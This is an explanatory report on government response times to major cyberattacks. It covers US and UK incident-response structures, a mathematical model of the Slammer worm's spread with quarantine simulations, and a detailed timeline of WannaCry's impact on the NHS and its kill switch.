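# Government response times to major cyberattacks, from WannaCry to the AI incidents of 2026

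## What response time means and who responds

A government responds to a cyberattack in steps. Officials notice the attack or hear of it, warn others, help to stop it, and sometimes publicly name the culprit and impose a penalty. A response time is the interval between two events, such as the launch of an attack and the first official warning. Companies and private individuals take part throughout, and sometimes act before any state does. Seven cases illustrate the range of responses: three worms, or self-copying malicious programs, called Slammer (2003), WannaCry (2017) and NotPetya (2017); the intrusions through SolarWinds software and Microsoft Exchange email servers, which defenders discovered late; and, from 2026, a set of flaws in the web programming language PHP and break-ins by AI agents at outside organisations.

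The response time for a single incident can vary widely depending on whether it is measured to containment or to public attribution. WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017 and was contained within hours, though not by a government. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted it that day by registering a web address that turned out to be its kill switch, a condition that makes malware stop when it is met. The US government publicly blamed North Korea in December, about seven months later. That delay does not necessarily mean officials were idle. Investigators need evidence that will stand up, and naming a foreign state is a diplomatic decision whose timing ministers choose, so a government may have known who was responsible for some time before saying so publicly.

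### The timed events and the basic terms

The clock starts when a worm is launched or an intruder first gains access to a network. Defenders usually learn the date of first access only afterwards, by working back through records, and it can move earlier as an investigation goes on. Detection is when a defender, which may be the victim, a security company or an agency, first recognises that an intrusion or outbreak is under way. The government may hear of it later still. The first official warning is the first alert a government agency issues to other agencies or to the public. Containment is when anyone stops the spread or cuts off the intruder's access. Public attribution is a government's official statement naming who was responsible. A sanction or criminal charge may accompany the attribution, follow it or never come.

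These events can happen in a different order. Someone may contain a worm before any agency has warned of it, and a company may name the likely culprit long before a government does. Containment may also have no single date. A worm with a kill switch stops everywhere at about the same time, but an intruder who has entered hundreds of networks has to be removed from each one. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, describes how attackers in the Exchange case left small remote-control scripts on servers, and the scripts kept working after the owners had repaired the original flaw. A statement that a government "took three months" therefore means little unless we know which events it is measured between.

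A worm is malicious software that copies itself to other machines without a person acting, whereas a malicious email attachment takes effect only when someone opens it. A worm searches for machines with the flaw it exploits and infects them. Each newly infected machine joins the search, so infections can multiply faster than people can confer about them.

A patch is a software update that removes a flaw, and it protects a machine only once the owner installs it. Matthews's *Newsweek* article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* quotes Theresa Payton, the White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, on the choice between installing patches quickly, which risks breaking systems that organisations depend on, and waiting, which leaves them exposed to attackers who now use AI. Sometimes there is no patch to install. A flaw that attackers can use before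 its maker has issued a fix is called a zero-day.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. In the form GAO describes, the attacker breaks into a software company's network and plants malicious code in the product before the company ships it. Customers then install the code themselves, so prompt updating, the usual defence against a worm, helps the attacker.

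Dwell time is the response time from an intruder's first access to a network until detection. It tends to be long in espionage, where the intruder benefits from staying hidden, and short in attacks that lock or destroy files, because the victim notices the damage. Estimates of dwell time depend on what records the victim kept. After the SolarWinds and Exchange intrusions, US agencies told GAO's auditors that uneven data preservation had limited the evidence they could collect.

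### Who does what in the United States

President Barack Obama divided the federal response to cyber incidents among agencies in July 2016, in the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads threat response, which means investigating at the victim's premises, gathering evidence, working out who was responsible and looking for ways to disrupt the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means giving victims technical help and searching for others at risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department since 2018, now does that work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence. An official notice reprinted by Government Technology compared a cyber incident to an arson, with the asset responders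 as the firefighters. Of the timed events, CISA mainly handles warning and containment, while the FBI and the intelligence agencies do the work that leads to attribution.

CISA's strongest tool is the emergency directive, a binding order to federal civilian agencies, such as an order to disconnect a compromised product. It does not bind private companies or cover the military's networks, and GAO noted that the Defense Department did not have to report to CISA under the two directives it examined. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the comparable role for the government's most sensitive networks, which officials call national security systems. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a memorandum under which the NSA's director can issue emergency directives for those systems and recommend how to respond to incidents on them. The NSA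 also passes intelligence and technical guidance to other agencies during a large incident.

When several agencies have to act together, the White House can convene a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, as it did for SolarWinds, the first of the seven cases in which it used one. Under PPD-41, the senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing body of officials from the agencies concerned. Two or more of those agencies can also request one. The government must form a group when an incident hits critical infrastructure whose failure could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The group normally includes the FBI, CISA and the intelligence office, and it may admit companies, states and foreign governments. It does not command its members, and each department keeps control of its own people and equipment.

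Under PPD-41, the federal government typically stays out of how a private company handles its business after an attack, and federal responders generally defer to the victim on whether to tell other companies and the public. If a significant federal interest calls for a public statement, responders coordinate it with the victim as far as possible. This protects companies that ask for help and probably makes them more willing to ask, but it can also delay the first official warning.

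Officials also depend on reports to learn of attacks. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, federal civilian agencies must report an incident within one hour of their central security team identifying it, and CISA returns a tracking number and a risk rating within another hour. Because the hour starts at identification, the deadline does not shorten dwell time. Reporting is voluntary for everyone else. Congress voted in 2022 to require critical infrastructure operators, such as power and water companies, to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. That requirement is not yet in force. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA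 Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

### The United Kingdom

Britain gives more of the work to one agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC leads the technical response to serious incidents and works with law enforcement, usually the National Crime Agency. According to its *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, the NCSC meets regularly with the victim and, where appropriate and if the victim asks, helps the victim deal with the lead government department. This is the ministry responsible for the victim's sector, such as the health ministry for a hospital. The most serious cases can go up to COBR, the committee in which ministers and officials manage national emergencies.

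The British scale, unlike the American one, gives its lowest number to the most severe attacks. ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system* describes six categories, from category one, a "national cyber emergency", to category six, a localised incident such as the hacking of one person, to which typically only the local police would respond directly. The NCSC leads the response to attacks in categories one to three. Category three covers attacks that have a serious effect on a large organisation or on local government, or that pose a considerable risk to central government or essential services.

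### What the companies hold

Software makers, security firms and cloud companies own most of the systems where attacks happen and most of the data that reveal them. Usually only the maker of a commercial program can write a patch for it. A security firm that watches many clients' networks can recognise a pattern that each client alone would miss, and a cloud company can see traffic on its own servers and cut off an account within minutes. A government agency can seldom do any of this on a private network without the owner's consent or a court order.

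CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) says that no single participant sees the whole of a major incident, and it lists internet providers and cloud companies among those with the clearest view of the affected systems. It also says that technology companies can sometimes disrupt the attackers. CISA can gather the relevant firms for a particular incident through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry.

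A newer arrangement deals with flaws before anyone has exploited them. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon that was launched in July. AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities use it to share the work of finding flaws, and engineers from industry and government check, rank and fix them. Officials said the project was needed because AI models were finding flaws on a scale they had not seen before. They declined to name the companies taking part.

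### The National Cyber Incident Response Plan

The federal government first published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 to implement PPD-41. In the December 2024 draft update, CISA describes the plan as a framework for coordination and not a step-by-step manual, because every incident differs. The plan is not binding on anyone outside the federal government.

The draft plan has two phases, detection and response, and both are broader than the timed events. The detection phase begins when someone identifies an incident that could warrant using the plan, so it excludes all of an intruder's dwell time. The response phase covers containment, recovery, investigation and attribution, so an agency could enter it quickly and still take months to name the attacker.

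Officials decide how much of the response system to activate using a severity scale from level 0 to level 5, with a colour for each level. The table below gives CISA's criteria in shortened form. Its "national interests" are public health and safety, national and economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and, at most levels, public confidence.

| Level | Colour | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
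| 0 | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to affect national interests |
| 2 | Yellow | May affect national interests |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of the national government or American lives |

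CISA scores incident reports on its own scale, which adds a blue tier for minor events between the national scale's white and green. The plan's procedures begin to apply at level 2, when some of the coordinating bodies may become involved. At level 3 an incident counts as a "significant cyber incident", and officials may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The main text of the draft has no further step for levels 4 and 5, so a level 5 ("black") attack would bring in the same bodies as a level 3 ("orange") one, presumably with more people and more senior attention.

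The agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. They weigh the effect on the country, the intelligence available and the geopolitical context. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, criticised PPD-41 for lacking a standard method of ranking incidents on the scale. CISA calculates a score for the reports it receives, using eight attributes such as the loss of function and the difficulty of recovery, but the update still called the national scale a qualitative baseline for discussion. Because the criteria are based on likely harm, officials may rate an attack highly before the damage is done. To do so they have to forecast that harm, and with a fast worm they would have very little evidence.

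CISA set no deadline in the main text for deciding the level or convening a group. The periods it did set apply afterwards. A review has 30 days once a coordination group has finished, and a formal declaration of a significant incident, which opens a federal response fund, lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary of Homeland Security renews it.

The update is late. CISA (2023) expected to publish an approved version by the end of 2024, but only a draft for public comment appeared that December. It was the first revision in eight years, according to Federal News Network's *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents*, and its cover carried a warning that it did not represent the government's final position. The comment period closed on 14 February 2025, and Matthews was still describing the update as a draft in late November 2026. The plan still in place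 is older than CISA, the agency that now carries out much of it.

CISA has lost staff and begun hiring again. The Los Angeles Times' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new U.S. cyber plan comes* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had cut about 1,000 employees and that the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director so far in the president's second term. *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report published by EdexLive, said that by late November the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add over 400 more. The White House also said it would reorganise its own cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but gave no completion date.

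## The Slammer worm of 2003 and the time available to stop a worm

Slammer, the oldest of the seven cases, infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes on Saturday 25 January 2003. It began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC, half past midnight on the US east coast, and infected at least 75,000 machines in all. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the outbreak mainly from traffic to blocks of internet addresses that normally received little or none, so the worm's probes stood out. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, according to a preliminary analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Code Red, a worm that infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001, had a doubling time of 37 minutes.

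Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. A single short message could overrun the memory set aside for it and make the server run the attacker's code. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, sent by UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send packets without waiting for a reply. Network delays had slowed Code Red because it had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer. A machine infected with Slammer sent packets to random addresses as fast as its internet link allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After about three minutes the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million a second, and growth slowed because parts of the network had no capacity left.

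The worm did harm through the traffic it generated; it carried no instructions to steal or destroy data. John Kristoff, then a network operator at a university, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines filled the university's external connection. Airlines cancelled flights, and the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. More than 13,000 Bank of America cash machines stopped working, according to Government Executive's *Government largely spared in latest cyberattack* (2003).

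### Who responded, and when

Private network operators worked out how to block the worm hours before any US agency published a notice about it. *Familiar welcome to the new year* (Bradner, 2003) reports that the first message reached the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list about 20 minutes after the outbreak began. At 1:28 a.m. Eastern time, about an hour after the start, someone posted the number of the port, or network channel, that the worm used. Most operators needed only that number to block it, and many sites did so within about an hour of the outbreak. Their filters relieved the congestion, but by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

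The Federal Computer Incident Response Center (FedCIRC), which then supported civilian agencies, posted a notice shortly after 8 a.m., some seven and a half hours after the outbreak began. FedCIRC had first published the advisory on 29 July 2002, according to Yasin (2003), *Agencies thwart SQL worm*. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center issued its first advisory at 1:41 p.m., more than 13 hours after the outbreak began, according to Roberts (2003), *Slow Slammer response points to NIPC woes*. Marcus Sachs, a White House cybersecurity official, said that most of the centre's researchers were at home, that the centre was moving into the new Department of Homeland Security, and that its staff were also busy with an issue related to Iraq. A spokesman for the centre denied any delay and said it published alerts only when it was sure they were correct and complete.

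A faster advisory that morning would have saved few machines, since even the first mailing-list message came about ten minutes too late. The official warning that could have made a difference came in July 2002, six months before the worm. Moore and colleagues write that Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, but the timeline in Nextgov's *Feds look for lessons from Internet worm* (2003) dates the patch to October.

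Federal agencies fared fairly well. Government Executive reported that the SANS Institute, a security research group, had found 360 affected addresses among more than 120,000 federal ones, though the count was unfinished. The Defense Department shut the port the worm used as a precaution and said that the worm had affected less than 10 per cent of its systems. Staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, contained the worm within two hours of discovering it, according to the lab's *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003). Patching probably helped, and so did the timing, because most offices had closed for the weekend.

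South Korea suffered more. The worm arrived there on Saturday afternoon, and seven in ten customers of the largest internet provider lost access. According to *Slammer Afterthought in Korea*, Choi's 2003 presentation to network engineers, the communications ministry stepped in after Korea Telecom told the press that it suspected cyberterrorism. Most providers seem to have had filters in place within three to four hours. APSTAR's *Analysis on Internet shutdown by slammer worm on Jan. 25th*, an informal summary of the government's report, attributes the disruption partly to the lack of a Korean root server, one of the top-level machines in the system that translates internet names into addresses, but Choi was not convinced. In December 2003 the ministry opened a centre to monitor the country's internet traffic around the clock. Its announcement, *정통부, 인터넷침해사고대응지원센터 개소* (2003), explains that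 the government had previously relied on victims to report incidents.

Slammer has never been publicly attributed. Datamation reported soon after the outbreak that initial investigations pointed to China. But when Moore and colleagues published their study that summer, nobody had claimed responsibility or found the first infected machine, and the code contained no identifying marks.

### The equation of spread

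Epidemiologists use a simple equation for an infection from which nobody recovers, and it describes a worm that picks its targets at random:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, N is the total number of vulnerable machines, infected or not, and dI/dt is the rate at which I grows. The contact rate, β, is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The term in brackets is the fraction of vulnerable machines not yet infected. It shrinks as the worm spreads, so more probes land on machines that are already infected. The equation can describe anything that copies itself from machine to machine, including a self-propagating AI system, if someone can estimate β.

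A worm that scans at random picks from the 2³² possible IPv4 addresses, about 4.3 billion, so each probe has an N/2³² chance of hitting one of the N vulnerable machines. If an infected machine sends r probes a second, then β = rN/2³².

At the start I is tiny compared with N, so the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = βI. Its solution is I = I₀e^(βt), where I₀ is the number of machines infected at the outset. The number has doubled when e^(βt) = 2, which happens at

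t = ln 2/β ≈ 0.693/β

For Slammer, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives an infection rate β of about 0.082 per second, or 4.9 new infections per machine per minute. The preliminary analysis by Moore and colleagues gives 7 a minute, which is 60 divided by 8.5. That figure appears to count one new infection per machine in each doubling time and to ignore the infections that the new victims cause in the meantime. β can also be estimated from the scanning rate. With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, it comes to 0.070 per second, which gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds, slightly slower than the measured one. A vulnerable population of about 88,000 would produce the measured doubling time, and the researchers regarded 75,000 as a minimum.

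The full solution, which holds for the whole outbreak, is

I(t) = N/(1 + (N/I₀ − 1)e^(−βt))

Plotted against time, it gives an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then very steep, then flat again as the worm runs out of targets. The table applies it to two worms that each start from one machine. The first has Slammer's doubling time and 75,000 potential victims, and the second has Code Red's doubling time and 360,000.

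| Time since release | Infected, Slammer's speed | Share of vulnerable machines | Infected, Code Red's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 1½ minutes | 1,500 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 | 19% | 1 |
| 2½ minutes | 54,900 | 73% | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 | 97% | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 75,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 hours | 75,000 | 100% | 29 |
| 12 hours | 75,000 | 100% | 240,000 |

Suppose a defence stops all further spread as soon as it starts. Against the Slammer-like worm, starting after one minute limits the outbreak to 133 machines. Starting after ten minutes is too late to prevent any infections, as is starting after three hours, roughly when the Korean providers had their filters in place. Against the worm with Code Red's speed, starting after three hours limits the outbreak to only 29 machines. WannaCry also spread slowly enough for one person to halt it on the day of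 its release.

### How fast a defence has to act

No real defence covers every machine at once, as the perfect one in that example does. A few months after Slammer, Moore, Shannon and colleagues published simulations of more realistic defences in *Internet Quarantine*. They modelled a worm based on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second from each infected one. They ran each case at least 100 times and reported the level of infection that 95 per cent of outbreaks stayed within after 24 hours. A defence succeeded if it kept infection to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines.

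"Internet Quarantine" compared two defences. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from a machine known to be infected, and defenders have to repeat this for every new victim. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains a known fragment of the worm, so a single description of the worm stops all copies. In both cases, the reaction time is the time from a machine's infection until every other machine has switched on the block, including the time needed to detect the infection and pass on the information.

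Blacklisting worked only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, while content filtering allowed up to two hours. The 20-minute limit follows from the equation, because with the simulation's settings an infected machine takes an average of 1/β, or just under 20 minutes, to infect another. If defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. If they take longer, the outbreak keeps growing. When blocking took two hours, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day.

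The simulated worm's settings imply that it doubled about every 14 minutes, faster than the real Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes. Both limits would be looser for a worm as slow as Code Red.

Faster worms left much less time. At 100 probes a second, keeping infection to 10 per cent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer sent more than 1,000 probes a second but had fewer potential victims than the simulated worms. Because β depends on the product of probe rate and potential victims, Slammer spread like a worm sending about 830 probes a second in the simulated population. By the 1/β rule, blacklisting would have had to work in about 12 seconds.

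These figures assume that everyone takes part. Moore and colleagues also modelled partial participation, using a map of the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the internet on the day Code Red broke out. When a randomly chosen 75 per cent of them filtered traffic at their customers' borders, with a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers held infection below 5 per cent, because most traffic between other networks passes through them. But when a worm sent 100 probes a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infection below 18 per cent, however fast they reacted, because it spread through the roughly 1 per cent of paths between vulnerable machines that they did not cover.

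The researchers concluded that worm defences would have to be automatic and would need extensive cooperation among providers. In the two minutes available against a worm like Slammer, a government could at most rely on filters that providers had already agreed to and installed. In 2003 many of the companies running large networks objected even to routine filtering. Kristoff paraphrases their view as "our job is to move packets", although many of them did temporarily block Slammer's port.

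### What the model leaves out

The equation assumes that an infected machine can always send at its full rate. Slammer matched the curve closely until its own traffic congested the network and its scanning abruptly levelled off. Moore and colleagues could not tell exactly when each machine was infected, so the table's 97 per cent at three minutes is probably too high. Lim, Jung and Yoon (2007), in *Simulation and Analysis of Slammer Worm Propagation With Automatic Quarantine*, note that Slammer's traffic also stopped routers from working, whereas earlier analyses assumed that infected machines stayed active until someone cleaned or isolated them. Neither effect helped defenders much, because the worm still infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

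Using a single β also assumes that all infected machines spread the worm at the same rate. The fastest infected machine the researchers observed sent 26,000 probes a second, more than six times the average. Chance also affects the spread, especially early on. In the *Internet Quarantine* simulations, the worm had infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours, but the 95th percentile was 80 per cent. Some worms favour addresses close to their host machine, which the researchers thought they could represent by raising β.

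In theory, a worm that spreads slowly at first could give defenders more time. In a message to the NANOG (2003) mailing list, David Moore wrote that a worm released from machines on slow home connections might need up to an hour to find its next victim. The security company Symantec was reportedly claiming that it had detected Slammer hours early. Moore doubted that anyone would have found such faint scanning suspicious at the time, because it would have been lost among the ordinary probes that reach every network.

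Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because all its packets looked alike and few important services used its port. If it had spread through the port that carries web traffic, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm. Content filtering fails against a worm that changes its form with each copy, because defenders would need a new description for every infected machine, and the time limit for responding would shrink towards that of blacklisting. Slammer's heavy scanning also made it easy to detect. Moore and colleagues estimated that if it had stopped scanning after ten minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

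## WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the outbreak. The US National Security Agency evidently knew of the flaw before the patch came out, because it had developed a tool to attack it, known as EternalBlue. Someone stole the tool, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. From then on anyone could use it against a Windows machine without the patch.

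The makers of WannaCry combined the tool with ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Each infected machine showed a demand for $300 to $600 in Bitcoin, searched its local network and random internet addresses for other machines with the flaw, and copied the worm to them. At first, many people assumed the infection had arrived in emails. According to a JD Supra summary of congressional testimony, WannaCry infected 7,000 computers in its first hour. If it started from one machine, the number of infections doubled about 13 times in that hour, or roughly once every five minutes, compared with every 8.5 seconds for Slammer. If the attackers released it on many machines at once, each doubling took longer.

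### Two months of warnings

England's National Health Service (NHS) had several weeks' notice of the flaw. In March and again in late April, NHS Digital, which ran the service's national IT systems, emailed alerts asking hospitals to install the patch. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, dates the alerts to 17 March and 28 April in its *Investigation* (2018). *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), by the health service's chief information officer, gives 16 March and 25 April, and says the second alert followed a warning of a specific threat from the telecoms company BT. By either account, hospitals had at least two weeks between the second alert and the attack.

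NHS Digital could only advise England's 236 trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and community services. Each trust was responsible for its own computers, and neither NHS Digital nor the Department of Health had a formal means of checking whether trusts had acted on an alert. NHS Digital offered voluntary inspections, and by the day of the attack it had inspected 88 trusts, none of which had passed. Two reviews commissioned by the health secretary had warned in July 2016 that a cyber attack could cut clinicians off from patient records, and had recommended that every organisation show evidence of what it was doing about security. The department published its formal response to the reviews in July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

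According to Smart, none of the 80 affected trusts had installed the March patch. Over half of local NHS organisations told his review that they had put off patching because they worried that the downtime would disrupt clinical services. Most of the infected devices used Windows 7, which the March patch covered. Many people blamed Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft no longer routinely patched, but it ran on only about 5 per cent of NHS equipment. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that XP machines tended to crash in the security company's tests before the worm could install itself. Even without the patch, trusts could have kept the worm out by tightening their firewalls.

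### Friday 12 May in the health service

The outbreak began at 07:44 UTC, or 8:44 am in Britain, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, and the first trusts reported problems late that morning. Just after 1 pm, when four trusts had reported attacks, NHS Digital alerted the Department of Health. The emergency team at NHS England, which coordinates the health service in a crisis, learned of the attacks at 1:06 pm. By 4 pm, 16 trusts had reported attacks, and NHS England declared a national major incident.

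At 4:55 pm NHS Digital sent a bulletin describing the technical details of the ransomware and giving advice on dealing with it. This was apparently the first service-wide warning of the day. Officials briefed the health secretary at 5 pm. According to the National Audit Office timeline, the decision that NHS England would lead the response came at 6:45 pm, almost three hours after the major incident began, although Smart says the emergency plans started at 4 pm.

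NHS England also asked every provider to report back by midnight. Uninfected providers had to confirm that they had installed the patch. Infected providers had to confirm that they had carried out repairs and that they could continue emergency care or had made other arrangements. Officials set up this check, which the service had lacked in March and April, in an afternoon and evening.

Emergency care was the first priority that weekend, followed by family doctors' surgeries (GP practices), which would reopen on Monday. By Sunday evening 3,486 practices, or 44 per cent by the auditors' count, had installed the necessary patches. NHS Digital sent 54 staff to help at hospitals. Two hospitals were still sending emergency patients elsewhere on Tuesday. NHS England stood the incident down at 5:30 pm on Friday 19 May, a week after it began.

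### The kill switch

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the worm, was 22 and worked from Ilfracombe, in south-west England, for the Los Angeles-based company Kryptos Logic. He was on holiday that day. Part of his job was to look for domains, or web addresses, that malware tries to contact. Criminals often use these domains to send orders to infected machines. If a domain is unregistered or has lapsed, a researcher can buy it and point it at a server, called a sinkhole, that records every infected machine that contacts it. Hutchins had registered several thousand of these domains in the previous year.

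MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published on his blog the day after the attack began, describes how he came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm to find a British threat-sharing platform full of posts about the NHS. Systems were failing across the country at the same time, which suggested to him that something other than email was spreading the infection. A fellow researcher sent him a sample. He ran it on an isolated machine, saw it try to reach an unregistered domain and bought the domain. It cost less than $11, according to a former US federal security chief's testimony to the House Science Committee.

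Each new copy of WannaCry first tried to connect to that domain, a long string of random-looking letters. It exited if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the machine's files and looked for other machines to infect. The connection always failed while nobody owned the domain, but once Hutchins's server answered, new copies shut themselves down. The switch did not unlock files that the worm had already encrypted. Kryptos Logic found that the program contacted the domain only when it started, so a copy that was already running could presumably keep scanning until it reached its 24-hour limit or someone restarted the machine, though the copies it planted elsewhere would have done nothing.

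Nobody outside the group that wrote the worm knows why it contained the check. The group may have wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy defence against researchers, who study malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system. Some sandboxes answer every web request, including requests for domains that do not exist, so a reply from an unregistered domain suggests that someone is examining the program. Another piece of malware, Necurs, tests for this with five random domains. WannaCry always used the same one, so registering that domain made every new copy behave as if it were in a sandbox.

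Hutchins says he registered the domain as part of his normal work, not on a whim, though he did not expect it to stop the worm. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that the practice is so common that someone was bound to register the domain. That is probably right, but any delay before another researcher did so would have let the worm spread further.

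### Afternoon or evening

The National Audit Office and Smart both say that Hutchins activated the kill switch on the evening of 12 May, but by his own account he bought the domain in the afternoon and realised in the evening that this had worked. At about 6:23 pm he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. About five minutes later the colleague reported that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Another researcher, Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint, had just tweeted the opposite. Hutchins settled the matter by running the sample twice. It did nothing when the domain was reachable, and it encrypted his test machine when the domain was blocked.

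The exact time of the purchase is less certain. Neino (2017) told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* that his team identified the check at about 10 am Eastern time, which is 3 pm in Britain. Wikipedia says the worm stopped at 15:03 UTC, or 4:03 pm in Britain, so one of the two may have confused British time with UTC. Silicon UK's *How One Security Reseacher Stopped WannaCry Ransomware Attack* puts the registration at about 4:30 pm. All three times are in the afternoon, so the auditors' "evening" is wrong for when the worm was contained. The table uses 4:03 pm, the most precise of the three, and counts from 8:44 am.

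| Event on 12 May | British time | Time since the outbreak began |
|---|---|---|
| First trusts report problems | Late morning | 2 to 3 hours |
| NHS England's emergency team hears | 1:06 pm | 4 h 22 min |
| NHS England declares a major incident | 4:00 pm | 7 h 16 min |
| The kill switch takes effect | 4:03 pm | 7 h 19 min |
| NHS Digital sends its bulletin | 4:55 pm | 8 h 11 min |
| Hutchins learns what the domain does | About 6:30 pm | 9 h 46 min |
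| NHS England takes the lead | 6:45 pm | 10 h 1 min |

The worm had probably stopped locking new machines by the time NHS Digital told hospitals how to deal with it. Nobody in government knew this, and officials had good reason to act as if the worm were still active, because the kill switch protected only computers that could reach its domain. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised network managers not to block the domain, and to set up a substitute inside their own networks if their machines could not reach it directly. Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked the domain for a time, which would have put their users at greater risk.

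The company also had to keep its servers running. Attackers flooded them with traffic, at first from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and Neino believed that some attackers wanted to disable the kill switch so the worm would spread again. The French authorities mistook two of the servers for part of the attack and shut them down (Leovy, 2017, *Pulling the plug on huge hacking*). The NCSC helped to prevent more such mistakes. It had also run the threat-sharing programme that gave Hutchins his first information, and it and the FBI used his data to warn victims. Neino told Congress that sharing this information was the response's largest success, though an incomplete one. He also complained that organisations had received no real guidance on what to do, while the media focused on who was to blame.

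### The effects on hospitals

WannaCry locked staff out of their devices at 34 trusts, 25 of them acute trusts, which run general hospitals. Another 46 trusts were not counted as infected but reported disruption. Some of these had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice did not reach them early enough on the Friday. Others shared data with an infected trust or had disconnected from the network that links NHS sites. Staff went back to pen and paper. The worm also infected 595 GP practices and eight other organisations.

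NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. That figure left out follow-up appointments, so officials used the usual ratio of follow-ups to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, though nobody counted the cancelled GP appointments or the diverted ambulances. The department did not know what the disruption had cost, but said no NHS organisation had paid the ransom.

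The worm hit the NHS and many other organisations indiscriminately. By the next day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to a Europol figure that Smart cites. The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, Russia's interior ministry and FedEx all reported infections, and Renault stopped production at several sites. US federal systems escaped infection, which the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee attributed partly to chance.

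### Why the health service was slow

The Department of Health had written a plan assigning responsibilities in a cyber attack but had never tested it locally. Trusts therefore did not know whom to tell, and some rang NHS England, some NHS Digital and some the police. It was also unclear at first who was in charge, because the department led on cyber security while NHS England led on operational emergencies. Officials first had to work out what was causing the failures and how many organisations they affected, whereas a train crash happens in one place and its scale soon becomes apparent.

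Messages from the national bodies did not always reach trusts, because many had lost email to the worm or had switched it off as a precaution. NHS Improvement, which oversaw the trusts, called their chief executives, and front-line staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England's IT team had no on-call rota, but staff came in voluntarily. When the National Crime Agency began investigating, it had to collect details such as internet addresses from each site, because no central body held them.

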